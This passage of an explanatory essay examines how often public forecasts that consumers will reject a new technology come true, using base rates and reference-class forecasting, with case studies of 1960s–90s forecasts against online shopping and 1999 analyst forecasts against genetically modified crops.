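# Forecasts that consumers will reject a new technology, and how often they come true

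## What a forecast of rejection says, and what a base rate is

A rejection forecast is a dated public statement that consumers will refuse a technology, abandon it, or stop adopting it. Journalists, analysts and campaigners have made such forecasts about genetically modified foods, microwave ovens, nuclear power, social media, smartphones and now artificial intelligence. AI shows why these forecasts are hard to judge, because dislike and use of it have risen together, and either trend alone would give the wrong idea of the other. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Over the same eleven months, the share who volunteered that they had never used an AI tool fell from 33 to 27 percent.

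### Three claims in one phrase

"Consumers will reject it" can mean that people will look at a new product and not buy it, so that adoption, the share of a population that owns or regularly uses a technology, stays close to zero. This version is the easiest to check, provided the forecaster has named a population, an adoption level and a date. Someone who says consumers will reject a technology that half the population already uses must mean something else.

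Forecasters who predict rejection usually mean that present users will leave or that growth has ended. Adoption falls if users leave, but it may stay level if growth ends. A peak claim is a rejection forecast that use or sales have already reached their highest level. Forecasters call the highest level that adoption finally reaches the ceiling. A peak claim can be true whether the ceiling is 8 percent of households, which makes a product niche, or 95 percent, which makes it universal.

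The remaining possibility is an institutional block, in which regulators, retailers, courts, investors or local authorities stop the technology, whatever individual buyers would choose. Writers on "backlash" often conflate this with a refusal by buyers. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* opens by warning that hatred of AI could slow its adoption, but its main evidence is a passage about "governmental or regulatory restrictions or prohibitions" from the prospectus of SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI. The article then cites two precedents, the Luddites, whose resistance proved futile, and nuclear power, which public protest helped to slow. In neither case were the opponents acting as consumers, since the Luddites were textile workers who broke machines and households don't buy reactors.

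The distinction matters because one person can be both a customer and an opponent. In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community by 65 to 24 percent. The opponents' reasons were mostly local, with 72 percent citing electricity costs and 64 percent citing water use. Someone who objects for these reasons can still use a chatbot. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites a CNBC count of 48 data center projects worth more than $150 billion that were blocked or delayed in 2025. This count is evidence of institutional blocks, though weaker than it looks because it includes delays. It provides almost no evidence about whether people will stop using AI.

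### The adoption curve, and four measures that part company

Adoption of a successful product tends to follow an S-shaped curve. At first few people own the product or have seen it at work, so it gains few new buyers each year. As more people buy it, more non-owners come across it, prices often fall, and the number of new buyers rises each year. Once most of the people who will ever buy it have done so, new buyers become scarce and the curve flattens towards its ceiling. Growth is fastest around the middle, when there are many owners and many potential buyers left.

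Take an invented village of 100 households and an appliance with a ceiling of about 80.

| Year | Households buying for the first time | Households owning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 26 |
| 5 | 19 | 45 |
| 6 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 | 10 | 71 |
| 8 | 5 | 76 |
| 9 | 2 | 78 |

First purchases peak in year 5, when fewer than half the households own the appliance. By year 7 first purchases have dropped by almost half, and a newspaper could truthfully report a collapse in sales to new customers while ownership is at a record high. An analyst in year 6 could use the sales figures to conclude correctly that sales had peaked, but could also use them to conclude wrongly that the village had tired of the appliance.

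The early years are no easier to interpret. Ownership of 2, 5 and then 12 households fits a product that will reach 80, but it could also fit one that will level off at 30. The data in year 3 don't show where ownership will level off, so forecasters who disagree about it are disagreeing mostly about things outside the data.

Sales also depend on how often owners replace the appliance, so they can fall even when no household gives it up. If about 80 households replace it every five years, they buy 16 a year. If makers improve it so that it lasts ten years, those households buy 8 a year.

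Average time spent can fall even as total use grows. Suppose the 45 owners of year 5 each use the appliance for 60 minutes a day, and the 16 households that join in year 6 each use it for 15. The average falls from 60 minutes to 48, though nobody has cut back. Late adopters are often lighter users, so a falling average can result from growth. It can also be an early sign that people are losing interest, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

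Approval is the measure furthest from behavior. A stated attitude is what people tell a survey they think or intend, not what they later buy or use, and it changes with the wording of the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys on AI. In one that offered a middle answer, 9 percent chose the positive option, compared with 34 percent on a differently worded question that asked only about more good or more harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the size of the gap varied. But people also use things they disapprove of, and their use counts towards adoption just as an enthusiast's does. Axios reports an interview with a 20-year-old student who felt that she had to learn to use AI to stay competitive for jobs, even where it conflicted with her ethics.

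Adoption is harder to define for embedded use, which is use of a technology inside another product without a separate decision to adopt it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49 percent used AI chatbots, while 60 percent read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another 10 percent were not sure whether they read them. People who cannot tell whether they have used a technology cannot deliberately refuse it. A forecaster who predicts that the public will reject AI therefore has to say whether reading a search summary counts as adoption, because the answer could determine whether the forecast is right.

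### Reference classes and the outside view

Once it is clear what a forecast claims, there are two ways to assess it. The obvious way is to study the technology itself, including its price, its faults and the mood of its critics. The other is to look at how similar cases ended.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information used in forecasting. Singular information, or case data, is evidence about the particular case. Distributional information, or base-rate data, is knowledge of how outcomes were distributed in similar situations. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect distributional information even when they have it.

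In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he had each member write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared. Fox answered that about 40 percent had never finished, and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Fox already knew this when he guessed about two years, like everyone else. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later.

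Kahneman and Tversky later called the team's way of guessing the inside view. They called the approach behind the question to Fox the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases ended. The reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to learn from. For rejection forecasts, the base rate is the share of a defined class of past forecasts that came true. Kahneman writes that the accuracy of Fox's figures in that one instance was surely a fluke, and that the case for the outside view has to rest on general grounds. The outside view usually gives a rough starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts for the particulars of the case.

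How far to adjust is a matter of arithmetic, and the 1977 report works an example. An editor likes a manuscript and expects it to sell 12,000 copies. Books of its category sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Pure guessing would score 50 percent, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the figure to a scale on which guessing is 0 and perfection is 1:

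2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6

The estimate then keeps 0.6 of the distance between the average and the editor's hunch:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

An editor who cannot tell manuscripts apart should forecast the average, 4,000, every time. The method was offered as a suggestion, with the warning that nobody had evaluated it systematically. Planners later developed the same idea into a working technique called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use on an actual project, a tram line in Edinburgh.

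The same calculation works for a forecast that few households will adopt a product. Suppose an analyst expects a new kitchen appliance to stall at 10 percent of households, comparable appliances reached 60 percent on average, and the analyst picks the more successful of two products 65 percent of the time. The weight on the analyst's forecast is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, so the corrected estimate is 60 + 0.3 × (10 − 60), or 45 percent. That is below the average but well above the analyst's forecast.

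The result depends heavily on the choice of class, and Kahneman and Tversky concede that this choice involves a trade-off. For the novel, the class of all hardcover novels provides plenty of data but resembles the book poorly, while the same author's earlier books resemble it closely but may be too few to cover what could happen. For AI chatbots, the candidates might include every consumer product ever launched, or only those that a third of the population had already tried. These would give very different numbers, so a forecaster could choose the class that gives the answer they want unless the class is defined before counting.

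Sometimes there seems to be no reference class. The 1977 report gives the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 as an example of an essentially unique problem, with little or no relevant distributional information. For some such problems, it suggests changing the quantity being compared. Development costs in different industries are hard to compare, but percentage overruns are easier, because they reflect how realistic planners are, and planners in every field share the same weaknesses. A similar change works here. A microwave oven and a social network have little in common as products, but forecasts that the public will reject them have a good deal in common, since in both cases someone extrapolates from a mood, a poll or a bad quarter.

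*Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) links the inside view to overly optimistic forecasts, because the inside view anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. Rejection forecasts are pessimistic, and most people who make them are not planners, so the theory does not directly cover them. The underlying mistake may still apply. Lasting refusal typically requires that the price does not fall far enough, that manufacturers do not fix the main fault, that no group finds an unplanned use, and that no company adds the technology to a product people already own. If each of these is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 41 percent. But success is also a chain of conditions, so only a count of past forecasts can show which kind of forecaster errs more often.

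### The odds of failure and the odds that a forecast of failure is right

Even if most new products fail, most forecasts of failure could be wrong, because the products that attract those forecasts may fail less often than new products in general.

The share of rejection forecasts that come true can be much lower than the share of new technologies that fail. Imagine 100 new products, of which 70 fail. Eighty never become widely known, and 66 of those fail. The other 20 become famous, and only 4 of them fail. Commentators have little reason to predict the rejection of a product nobody has heard of, so suppose that each famous product draws one rejection forecast and the obscure ones draw none. Then 4 of the 20 forecasts come true, which makes the base rate for rejection forecasts 20 percent.

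Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. Rejection forecasts cover 4 of the 70 failures (5.7 percent) and 16 of the 30 survivors (53 percent). The chance of failure given a forecast is therefore (0.057 × 0.70) ÷ 0.20, or 0.20. In this example, a product that attracts a rejection forecast is more likely to last because it is more likely to be famous.

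Forecasters can show some skill even if most of their forecasts are wrong. Suppose they predicted rejection for only 8 of the famous products, and 3 of those failed. They would be right 37.5 percent of the time, nearly twice the 20 percent expected from picking famous products at random. Compared with the 70 percent failure rate of all products, the same record would look like incompetence, so the base rate has to come from the products they were choosing among.

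Technologies that survive also keep attracting forecasts of rejection. A gadget that disappears after two years can attract two years of these forecasts, while a technology that lasts forty years can attract forty years of them, nearly all wrong. Counting every forecast separately therefore lowers the base rate, and counting each technology once gives a different figure. People can also bias the base rate upward by remembering the one critic who foresaw a famous flop and forgetting the rest.

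## Collecting past forecasts and wording them so they can be scored

Estimating how often rejection forecasts come true requires a set of past forecasts and a rule for scoring each one right or wrong. But the forecasts people remember are a poor sample of all those made, and few forecasters worded theirs with scoring in mind.

### Forecasts, warnings and wishes

The collector first has to decide whether a statement is a forecast. "This may be unsafe" is a warning, and "people should refuse this" is a wish. Neither is a claim about what people will do, so sales figures cannot show whether it was right. For example, a product can be unsafe even if everybody buys it.

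Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll* collects examples of all of these from 1995, by the astronomer Clifford Stoll, a critic of internet hype. "I just want people to be more skeptical about it" is a wish. His remark that the network was "open turf for fraud" is a warning. "No computer network with pretty graphics can ever replace the salespeople" is a forecast, because shops that thrive without salespeople would count against it.

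Campaigners often phrase a wish as a forecast, since predicting a boycott may help to start one. The collector cannot know what they privately expected, so he or she goes by the wording, including statements that consumers "will" reject a product and excluding statements that they "should". A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met. For example, a forecast that people will refuse a product unless its price falls is not counted if the price falls.

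### What to record, and how to fill the gaps

In 1999 the research firm Forrester predicted that 49 million US households would spend more than $184 billion online in 2004. The forecast is quick to score because *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* gives the forecaster, date, population, measure, threshold and deadline. The Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2005* puts online retail sales in 2004 at $76 billion, less than half the forecast amount.

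Rejection forecasts are seldom so complete. Digital Trends' *Top 10 bad tech predictions* quotes the British businessman Alan Sugar as saying in 2005 that the iPod, Apple's music player, would be "dead, finished, gone, kaput" by next Christmas. Sugar gave a deadline, though "next Christmas" could mean 2005 or 2006. He named no country and no level of sales that would count as dead. These gaps don't matter here because the iPod went on to sell better than ever, but in closer cases they can decide whether a forecast counts as right. The collector should therefore choose rules for filling them before looking up what happened.

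| Missing entry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Record the publication and note that the speaker is unnamed |
| Date | Discard the statement |
| Population | Use the country whose readers the speaker was addressing |
| Measure | Use the official statistic closest to the activity in question |
| Threshold | Strict score: give a verdict only if every reasonable reading leads to the same one. Lenient score: read "flop" as less than 5 percent of the market or population |
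| Deadline | Strict score: use the latest data. Lenient score: use the date the source looks ahead to, or else ten years |

The 5 percent figure is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance prevents collectors from later picking the number that gives the verdict they hoped for. Other claims need no such figure. If the forecaster said that users would leave, the test is whether adoption at the deadline is lower than on the day of the forecast. A claim that a technology has peaked is wrong if any later year exceeds the supposed peak.

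Each forecast then gets two scores. The strict score judges it exactly as worded, including its measure, place and deadline. The lenient score also counts it as right if its main direction held in a large market or on a related measure. Both are needed because strict scoring penalizes forecasters who were broadly right but worded their forecasts loosely, while lenient scoring counts too many forecasts as right. Lenient scoring may fill gaps in the wording but may not override anything the forecaster specified.

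### Remote shopping, 1966 and 1995

Time's *The Futurists*, a 1966 essay about life in the year 2000, describes a housewife using a video phone to examine the local supermarket's grapefruit from her living room. According to the essay, skeptics among the futurists predicted that "remote shopping, while entirely feasible, will flop" because women enjoy leaving home, want to touch the goods and want to be able to change their minds. The forecast belongs to these unnamed skeptics, though the writer's use of "fortunately" shows that the magazine sympathized with them.

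Stoll's column "The Internet? Bah!" appeared in the Newsweek issue of February 27, 1995, according to The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017). Elon University's database of early internet predictions dates it February 1, so dates are worth checking against the original. The database entry reproduces the passage on shopping, in which Stoll listed enthusiasts' promises of point-and-click catalogs, airline tickets, restaurant reservations, sales contracts, and the end of stores. He then asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and answered that the network lacked salespeople. Elsewhere in the column, he replied "Uh, sure" to the prediction that people would buy books and newspapers online.

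In the passage on shopping, Stoll implied his forecast through sarcasm and did not state outright what shoppers would do. He was plainer that year when he told the magazine Computerworld, "I do not perceive an upcoming fountain of commerce". He again gave the lack of a salesperson as his reason. That interview is also in Elon University's database.

| Entry | Skeptics in Time | Stoll in Newsweek |
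|---|---|---|
| Date | 1966 | February 27, 1995 |
| Population | American housewives, by implication | American shoppers, by implication |
| Measure | None | None, but he named airline tickets and books |
| Threshold | "Flop" | None |
| Deadline | None, but the essay looks ahead to 2000 | None |
| Strict score | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lenient score | Right | Wrong |

The closest official measure for both is the online share of US retail sales. The government's first separate estimate was 0.64 percent for the last quarter of 1999, as Supermarket News reported at the time. The Commerce Department later put the 1998 share at 0.2 percent. For 1996, *Chasing Retail's Tail* (Davis, 2000) cites a private estimate from Forrester of $700 million, or about 0.03 percent of all retail sales. The later shares come from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a Federal Reserve copy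 of the official series, and from the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

| Period | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|
| 1996 | About 0.03 percent (private estimate) |
| 2000 | 0.8 to 1.0 percent |
| 2005 | 2.5 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17.1 percent |

E-commerce's share of retail sales rose again in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 18%, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). That is inconsistent with any reasonable reading of "flop" and with any reading of Stoll's column, so both forecasts fail the strict test.

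The skeptics of 1966 do better than their reputation on the lenient test. The essay is about 2000, when Americans still did about 99 percent of their retail spending offline. Supermarket shopping, the essay's example, had hardly moved online. Davis puts online grocery sales at $513 million, roughly 0.1 percent of what grocery stores sold in 1999. Any threshold above 1 percent gives the same result. The online share of retail spending did not pass 5 percent until the last quarter of 2011.

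The verdict still depends on measuring money rather than adoption. Forrester counted more than 17 million households shopping online by the end of 1999, about one in six, so remote shopping had passed 5 percent adoption before the deadline. The skeptics keep their lenient "right" because a related measure is enough for that score, but it is generous.

Stoll's forecast would get the same generous score if it were tested against total retail sales, since 2.5 percent of them were online ten years after his column. But he had named specific things that people would not buy online, and within the decade people were buying them there. Amazon opened its online bookshop in 1995, and by the end of that year Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online. By 2005, according to the Census Bureau, firms that arrange travel and take reservations were earning 33 percent of their revenue online. Stoll was right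 to doubt that stores would become obsolete, since they still take more than four-fifths of retail spending, but in 2010 he conceded that he had been wrong about the rest.

Optimistic forecasts from the period were also wrong when measured against the same data series. InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* reports a Forrester forecast that 6 percent of US consumer retail spending would be online by 2003. The official share that year was between 1.6 and 1.9 percent.

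### Why neither forecast gets a Brier score

A Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. People who predict rejection almost never state a probability, and reading "will flop" as 100 percent would penalize them for a certainty they may not have felt. The only forecast Time reported as a probability was about war and came from experts at the research institute Rand.

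Suppose instead that someone in 1995 had put a 90 percent chance on online sales being below 5 percent of US retail in 2005, and the same chance on 2015. The shares turned out to be 2.5 percent and, by the Commerce Department's count, 7.2 percent:

2005: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
2015: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The average is 0.41, which is worse than answering 50 percent both times. Two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, but the example shows how heavily the score penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

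### Where old forecasts come from

Old forecasts are easiest to find in lists of the worst ones, but such lists can't be used to estimate a base rate. Digital Trends chose its ten because they were wrong, so their success rate is zero however skilled forecasters are in general. Stoll is on the list for his column, but in the same year he also predicted that within ten years somebody would figure out how to charge for information on the internet. That forecast came true, since newspapers were selling online subscriptions well before 2005, but a list of failed forecasts leaves it out.

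Some of the most familiar quotations are also false, and scoring them would count forecasts that the person never made. Digital Trends itself calls it an urban legend that Bill Gates said nobody would need more than 640K of memory. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* similarly misrepresents Stoll's column. It reprints the whole text, but its introduction says Stoll predicted that the internet would die after 1996, and puts in quotation marks a sentence about hardware and software topping out in the mid-1990s. Neither is in the column. In an interview the same year as the column, which Elon University excerpts, Stoll said of the internet, "It's going to thrive".

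Correct forecasts of failure tend to be forgotten along with the product. Digital Trends' entry on Sugar mentions three of his own products that flopped: a games system, a pen-based device called the Pen Pad, and a combined telephone and email machine called the Emailer. Any reviewer who wrote that shoppers would ignore the Emailer was right, but probably nobody quotes that review now. A collection of forecasts compiled from memory will therefore miss many of the correct ones.

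A better collection starts from a sampling frame, a source that determines which forecasts are included before anyone knows or looks up how they turned out. The simplest is a firm's yearly list of predictions. The research firm Gartner publishes such predictions, including one in 2023 that consumers would cut back on social media. The collector includes every item from every year's list. Most will have a date, and many will have a number and a deadline. However, a firm that sells advice on new technology has a commercial reason to predict change.

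A newspaper archive offers forecasts from a wider range of people. The collector first chooses the search terms, newspapers and years, then reads every result, or every tenth if there are too many. Elon University found that the most common sign of a prediction is the word "will" and its variants. But a search for "will" also finds predictions that the writer disputes. Stoll's passage on shopping includes "Stores will become obsolete", a promise he was mocking, and a careless reader could record him as predicting the end of shops. Someone therefore has to read each result in context, and ideally two people should score it separately.

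The Elon University database is the closest thing to a ready-made list of past forecasts to sample from. It holds more than 4,200 statements about the future of the internet, made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. According to Elon University, the team spent a month listing 200 internet personalities and eight months searching books, newspapers and periodicals, and took any prediction it found, whoever had made it. The team did not sort the predictions into right and wrong, so the database includes remarks that a list of embarrassingly wrong predictions would leave out. One example, recorded with its source, is the writer Tom Forester's observation in 1992 that automated "homes of the future" had "left consumers cold".

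Elon University's Early ’90s Predictions Database has fields for each statement's speaker, date and publication, but none for a threshold or a deadline, so a scorer would have to supply those. According to *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*, the team left out statements without a clear date and warned that reporters may have altered what people said. The search also began with people who were prominent enough to list in 2003, and book authors are slightly over-represented.

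The larger limitation for estimating a base rate is that the whole database concerns one technology, the internet, which had plainly succeeded by the time the students began. Forecasts that the public would refuse it are therefore all wrong for the same reason. If each technology counts once, the thousands of statements add only one case.

The cases examined from here on, from genetically modified foods to smartphones and a handful of failed products, come from none of these frames. They were chosen because they are well known, so they are not a random sample. Including famous successes lowers the share of correct rejection forecasts and including famous failures raises it, by amounts that nobody has measured. A tally of these cases can therefore give only a rough estimate of how often rejection forecasts come true.

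## Genetically modified foods: the forecasts of 1999 and what followed

The forecasts about genetically modified (GM) crops are easier to check than most, because several came from investment analysts, who tend to give dates and numbers. A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding one from another species. The most widely planted varieties tolerate herbicide, resist insects, or do both. Herbicide tolerance lets a farmer spray a weedkiller without killing the crop. Insect resistance comes from a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars.

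Farmers in the Americas took up these seeds quickly. *Global Status of Commercialized Transgenic Crops* (James, 2002) reports 4.3 million acres worldwide in 1996 and 69.5 million in 1998. Clive James chaired ISAAA, which promotes the technology and takes money from biotech companies, foundations and governments. Meanwhile, food companies and supermarkets in Europe were dropping GM ingredients.

### The banks' warnings

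On May 21, 1999, Timothy Ramey, an analyst at Deutsche Bank's American arm, published a report for investors called "GMOs Are Dead", referring to genetically modified organisms. edie's *European bank warns against investing in GMOs* quotes the main passages. Ramey predicted that GM crops, until then the main reason to buy shares in seed companies, would become a "pariah", and he advised clients to sell those shares. He thought the crops were safe and useful, and added that the same arguments could be made for nuclear power. Forecasters expected about 84 million acres of GM crops in 1999 and more than 140 million in 2001. Ramey wrote that if his concerns were valid, the 2001 figure was "clearly at risk".

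The Guardian made the report famous that August with *GM (Genetically Modified food) investors told to sell their shares* (Brown and Vidal, 1999), which quotes Ramey's view that GM crops were becoming "a liability to farmers". Buyers had begun to pay more for non-GM grain, and if that trend continued, the premium would far exceed what farmers gained from GM seed. According to a Daily Mail story of the same day, Ramey also expected "virtually all others" in the food business to follow the British companies that had given up GM ingredients.

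Deutsche Bank's sequel, *Du Pont* (1999), is dated July 12 and subtitled "AgBiotech: Thanks, but no thanks?" Nine months earlier, its analysts, Frank Mitsch and Jennifer Mitchell, had first said they feared the industry was going the way of nuclear power in the United States. Multinational Monitor's *Biotech Futures* (2000) describes the three futures they considered. Consumers might accept GM food so completely that the seed became a low-margin commodity, new regulation might stifle GM food, or consumers might prefer what they already ate. Mitsch and Mitchell thought the third was leading in Europe and could easily spread to the United States. They also forecast that non-GM crops would sell at a premium, in what Farmers Weekly's *Sell GM shares, warns major bank* (1999) called a two-tier market. Deutsche Bank (1999) found one sign of this at DuPont, which championed GM crops while marketing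 one of its own soybeans as non-GM.

Another investment bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, issued a warning in December. Ingham and Johnston (1999) reported it for the Express, a British newspaper that was campaigning for tighter controls on GM crops. The bank's analysts wrote that the industry suffered from "negative momentum" and that progress with GM crops "no longer appears inevitable to us". They too compared GM crops with nuclear power, as sound science that the public would not accept.

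Farmers gave the pessimists better evidence than any opinion poll did. Kilman (1999), a Wall Street Journal reporter, met Boyd Ebberson, a Nebraska farmer who had spent nearly $160,000 on GM seed that spring. The seed had worked as advertised, and he let his son eat the soybeans straight from the field, but he was switching all 6,000 acres back to conventional seed because he could not tell who would buy the next harvest. Some seed dealers expected their GM sales to drop by 20 percent or more, and a senior executive at Pioneer Hi-Bred, the biggest American seed company, predicted "some slippage". Kilman concluded that sales of GM seed would probably fall for the first time in 2000.

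### The analysts who disagreed

Many other analysts expected opposition to subside within a few years, including Christopher Crooks of Janney Montgomery Scott and James Wilbur of Salomon Smith Barney, according to Knox (1999) in the Philadelphia Inquirer. In Multinational Monitor, Alex Hittle of A.G. Edwards guessed that farmers would plant about as much GM seed in 2000 as in 1999. William Fiala of Edward Jones thought a backlash was common with any new technology and that the industry would overcome it once it had products that benefited shoppers, such as foods with added vitamins. Even Mitsch thought those products were only three to five years away.

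Some in the industry made bolder forecasts. A seed-company executive told journalists in Tokyo that GM soybeans would cover 65 percent of US soybean acres in 2000, according to a report archived by IATP, an American farm-policy institute.

### Scoring the forecasts

James's world totals allow a check on the claims about acreage.

| Year | GM crops worldwide, million acres | Change on the year before |
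|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 69.5 | |
| 1999 | 98.6 | +42 percent |
| 2000 | 109.2 | +11 percent |
| 2001 | 130.0 | +19 percent |
| 2002 | 145.0 | +12 percent |

Ramey's narrow warning held, since farmers planted 130 million acres worldwide in 2001, about 7 percent short of the expected 140 million. It is unclear which countries the 140 million covered. According to edie, Ramey's report gave figures for the United States, Canada and Argentina. His figure for 1997 was 14 million acres, about half of James's world count for that year, so he was probably not counting the whole world. James (2001), in *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops*, put those three countries at 50.7 million hectares in 2001, or about 125 million acres. Plantings fell short whichever countries he meant, because even the world total was below 140 million. The scope only affects how late plantings reached that level.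 The world passed it in 2002, while the three countries together reached about 138 million acres that year.

The soybean forecast was wrong in much the same way. According to Progressive Grocer's *Biotech Crop Plantings Jumped 20 Percent in 2001* (2002), GM varieties covered 54 percent of US soybean acres in 2000, well below the forecast 65 percent, but the share reached 68 percent in 2001. In both cases, adoption reached the level the optimists had forecast roughly a year later than they expected.

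Judged by acreage, the nearest measure, Kilman's forecast of a fall in seed sales did not come true. World plantings grew by 11 percent in 2000. James put US plantings that year at about 75 million acres, while *Agricultural Biotechnology Market Status* (1999), a set of slides that favored the technology, had projected just over 70 million for 1999. Growth had slowed sharply, though, and Hittle's guess of a flat year was close for the United States.

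The two-tier market did form, but as a niche. Frost (1999), reporting for Reuters, found American grain dealers paying premiums of up to 10 cents a bushel for non-GM corn and soybeans. A September 1999 survey of 100 grain elevators, the depots where farmers deliver their harvest, found that 10 percent were separating the two kinds, between 1 and 3 percent paid a premium, and none paid less for GM grain. The survey is from the same industry-friendly slides. Four years later, GMWatch's *Non-GMO premiums on the rise this year* (2003), from a group that campaigns against GM crops, reported that the premiums were growing because farmers intended to plant GM varieties on 80 percent of soybean acres and conventional beans had become scarce. This was nearly the reverse of Ramey's forecast that the premium would drive farmers away from GM seed.

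The headline's forecast was wrong by a wide margin. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026) reports a record 216.0 million hectares of GM crops worldwide in 2025, which is about 534 million acres, or 5.4 times the 1999 area. ISAAA counts differently, and Human Progress' *The global proliferation of GM crops* quotes its 2024 total of 218.7 million hectares. Comparing ISAAA's 2024 figure with AgbioInvestor's 2025 figure would therefore show a decline that neither organization found.

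GM varieties covered 96 percent of US soybean acres and more than 90 percent of corn and upland cotton acres in 2025, according to USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%* (2026) puts the 2026 shares at 95 percent for soybeans, 92 for corn and 94 for upland cotton, all slightly lower than the year before. A claim that these shares have peaked might now be right, since hardly any conventional acres remain to convert.

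| Forecast | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| GM crops are "dead" (Ramey) | Wrong | Right, in Europe |
| GM crops will become a "pariah" (Ramey) | No verdict | Right, in Europe |
| They will be a liability to farmers (Ramey) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Virtually all food companies will drop them (Ramey) | Wrong | Wrong |
| 140 million acres in 2001 is at risk (Ramey) | Right | Right |
| A premium for non-GM crops will develop (Mitsch and Mitchell) | Right | Right |
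| Opposition will subside in a few years (Crooks, Wilbur) | Wrong | Right, in the US |
| GM soybeans on 65 percent of US acres in 2000 (seed executive) | Wrong | Wrong |

Ramey's "pariah" forecast can't be strictly judged because he did not say whose opinion he meant. British supermarkets were already avoiding GM ingredients, while American farmers never stopped buying GM seed. The table omits the Credit Suisse analysts' forecast because "no longer appears inevitable" is compatible with any outcome. If their comparison with nuclear power meant that planting would stop, they were wrong.

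In the lenient column, the analyst who thought GM crops were finished and those who thought the opposition was finished both receive credit, because each side described one continent well. Both sides also assumed that the other continent would follow.

### Where rejection was real

US corn sales to Europe fell from 70 million bushels in 1997 to 3 million the following year, according to Seed World's *What if Consumers Don’t Love Biotech?* (2017). Sales fell mainly because the European Union had not approved some of the varieties that American farmers grew, and exporters who mixed grain from thousands of farms could not promise to keep those varieties out. Shoppers played little part in the drop. By 1999, as Volkers reported for BioWorld, the processors ADM and Staley were accepting only corn that the EU had approved.

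European farmers still grow almost no GM crops. The EU permits only one, an insect-resistant maize, and since 2015 it has let member states ban even that. AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) reports that Europe's GM area grew by 179,000 hectares (37 percent) in 2024, which implies a total of about 660,000 hectares, or 0.3 percent of the world's GM area.

The GM products that failed did so for different reasons. The Flavr Savr tomato, which the Californian company Calgene began selling in 1994, was the first GM whole food on the market. It softened more slowly than other tomatoes, and shoppers bought it even at a higher price. But Calgene could not grow and ship it at a profit, and it was gone within a few years. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that consumers refused GM food, though people often cite it as proof. In Britain, shoppers bought GM tomato paste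 in clearly labeled cans from 1996, when it was cheaper by weight than the ordinary kind. Supermarkets dropped it in 1999 as the public turned against GM food.

Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, which carried a Bt gene against the Colorado potato beetle, is a clearer case of institutions blocking a product. Progressive Grocer reported that American farmers shunned GM potatoes, sugar beets and sweet corn because major food companies said they wouldn't buy them. A few fast-food chains and makers of fries and chips buy so much of the potato crop that NewLeaf could not succeed without them, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001. Monsanto shelved its herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, after foreign millers warned that they might stop buying American wheat altogether.

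Some of these refusals did not last. Food companies blocked GM sugar beets in 2001, but by 2016 GM varieties made up more than 95 percent of the US sugar beet area, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. farmers have ‘nearly universally adopted’ GMO seeds* (2016). Someone who checked only in 2001 would have recorded a permanent rejection. In 2016 no farmer anywhere was growing GM wheat commercially, but Argentina has since approved a drought-tolerant variety, which American regulators cleared in 2024.

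### How both outcomes can hold

The explanation starts with the farmer, who chooses the seed and gets the benefits. Kilman reports that growers paid 25 percent more for GM seed because it saved them spraying and plowing. *Diffusion of genetically modified crop technology* cites a review of 147 studies in which GM crops had, on average, 21 percent higher yields and 69 percent higher farm profits. Shoppers who dislike GM food can affect the farmer's choice of seed only if their dislike lowers the price of the crop or costs the farmer a buyer, as Ebberson feared.

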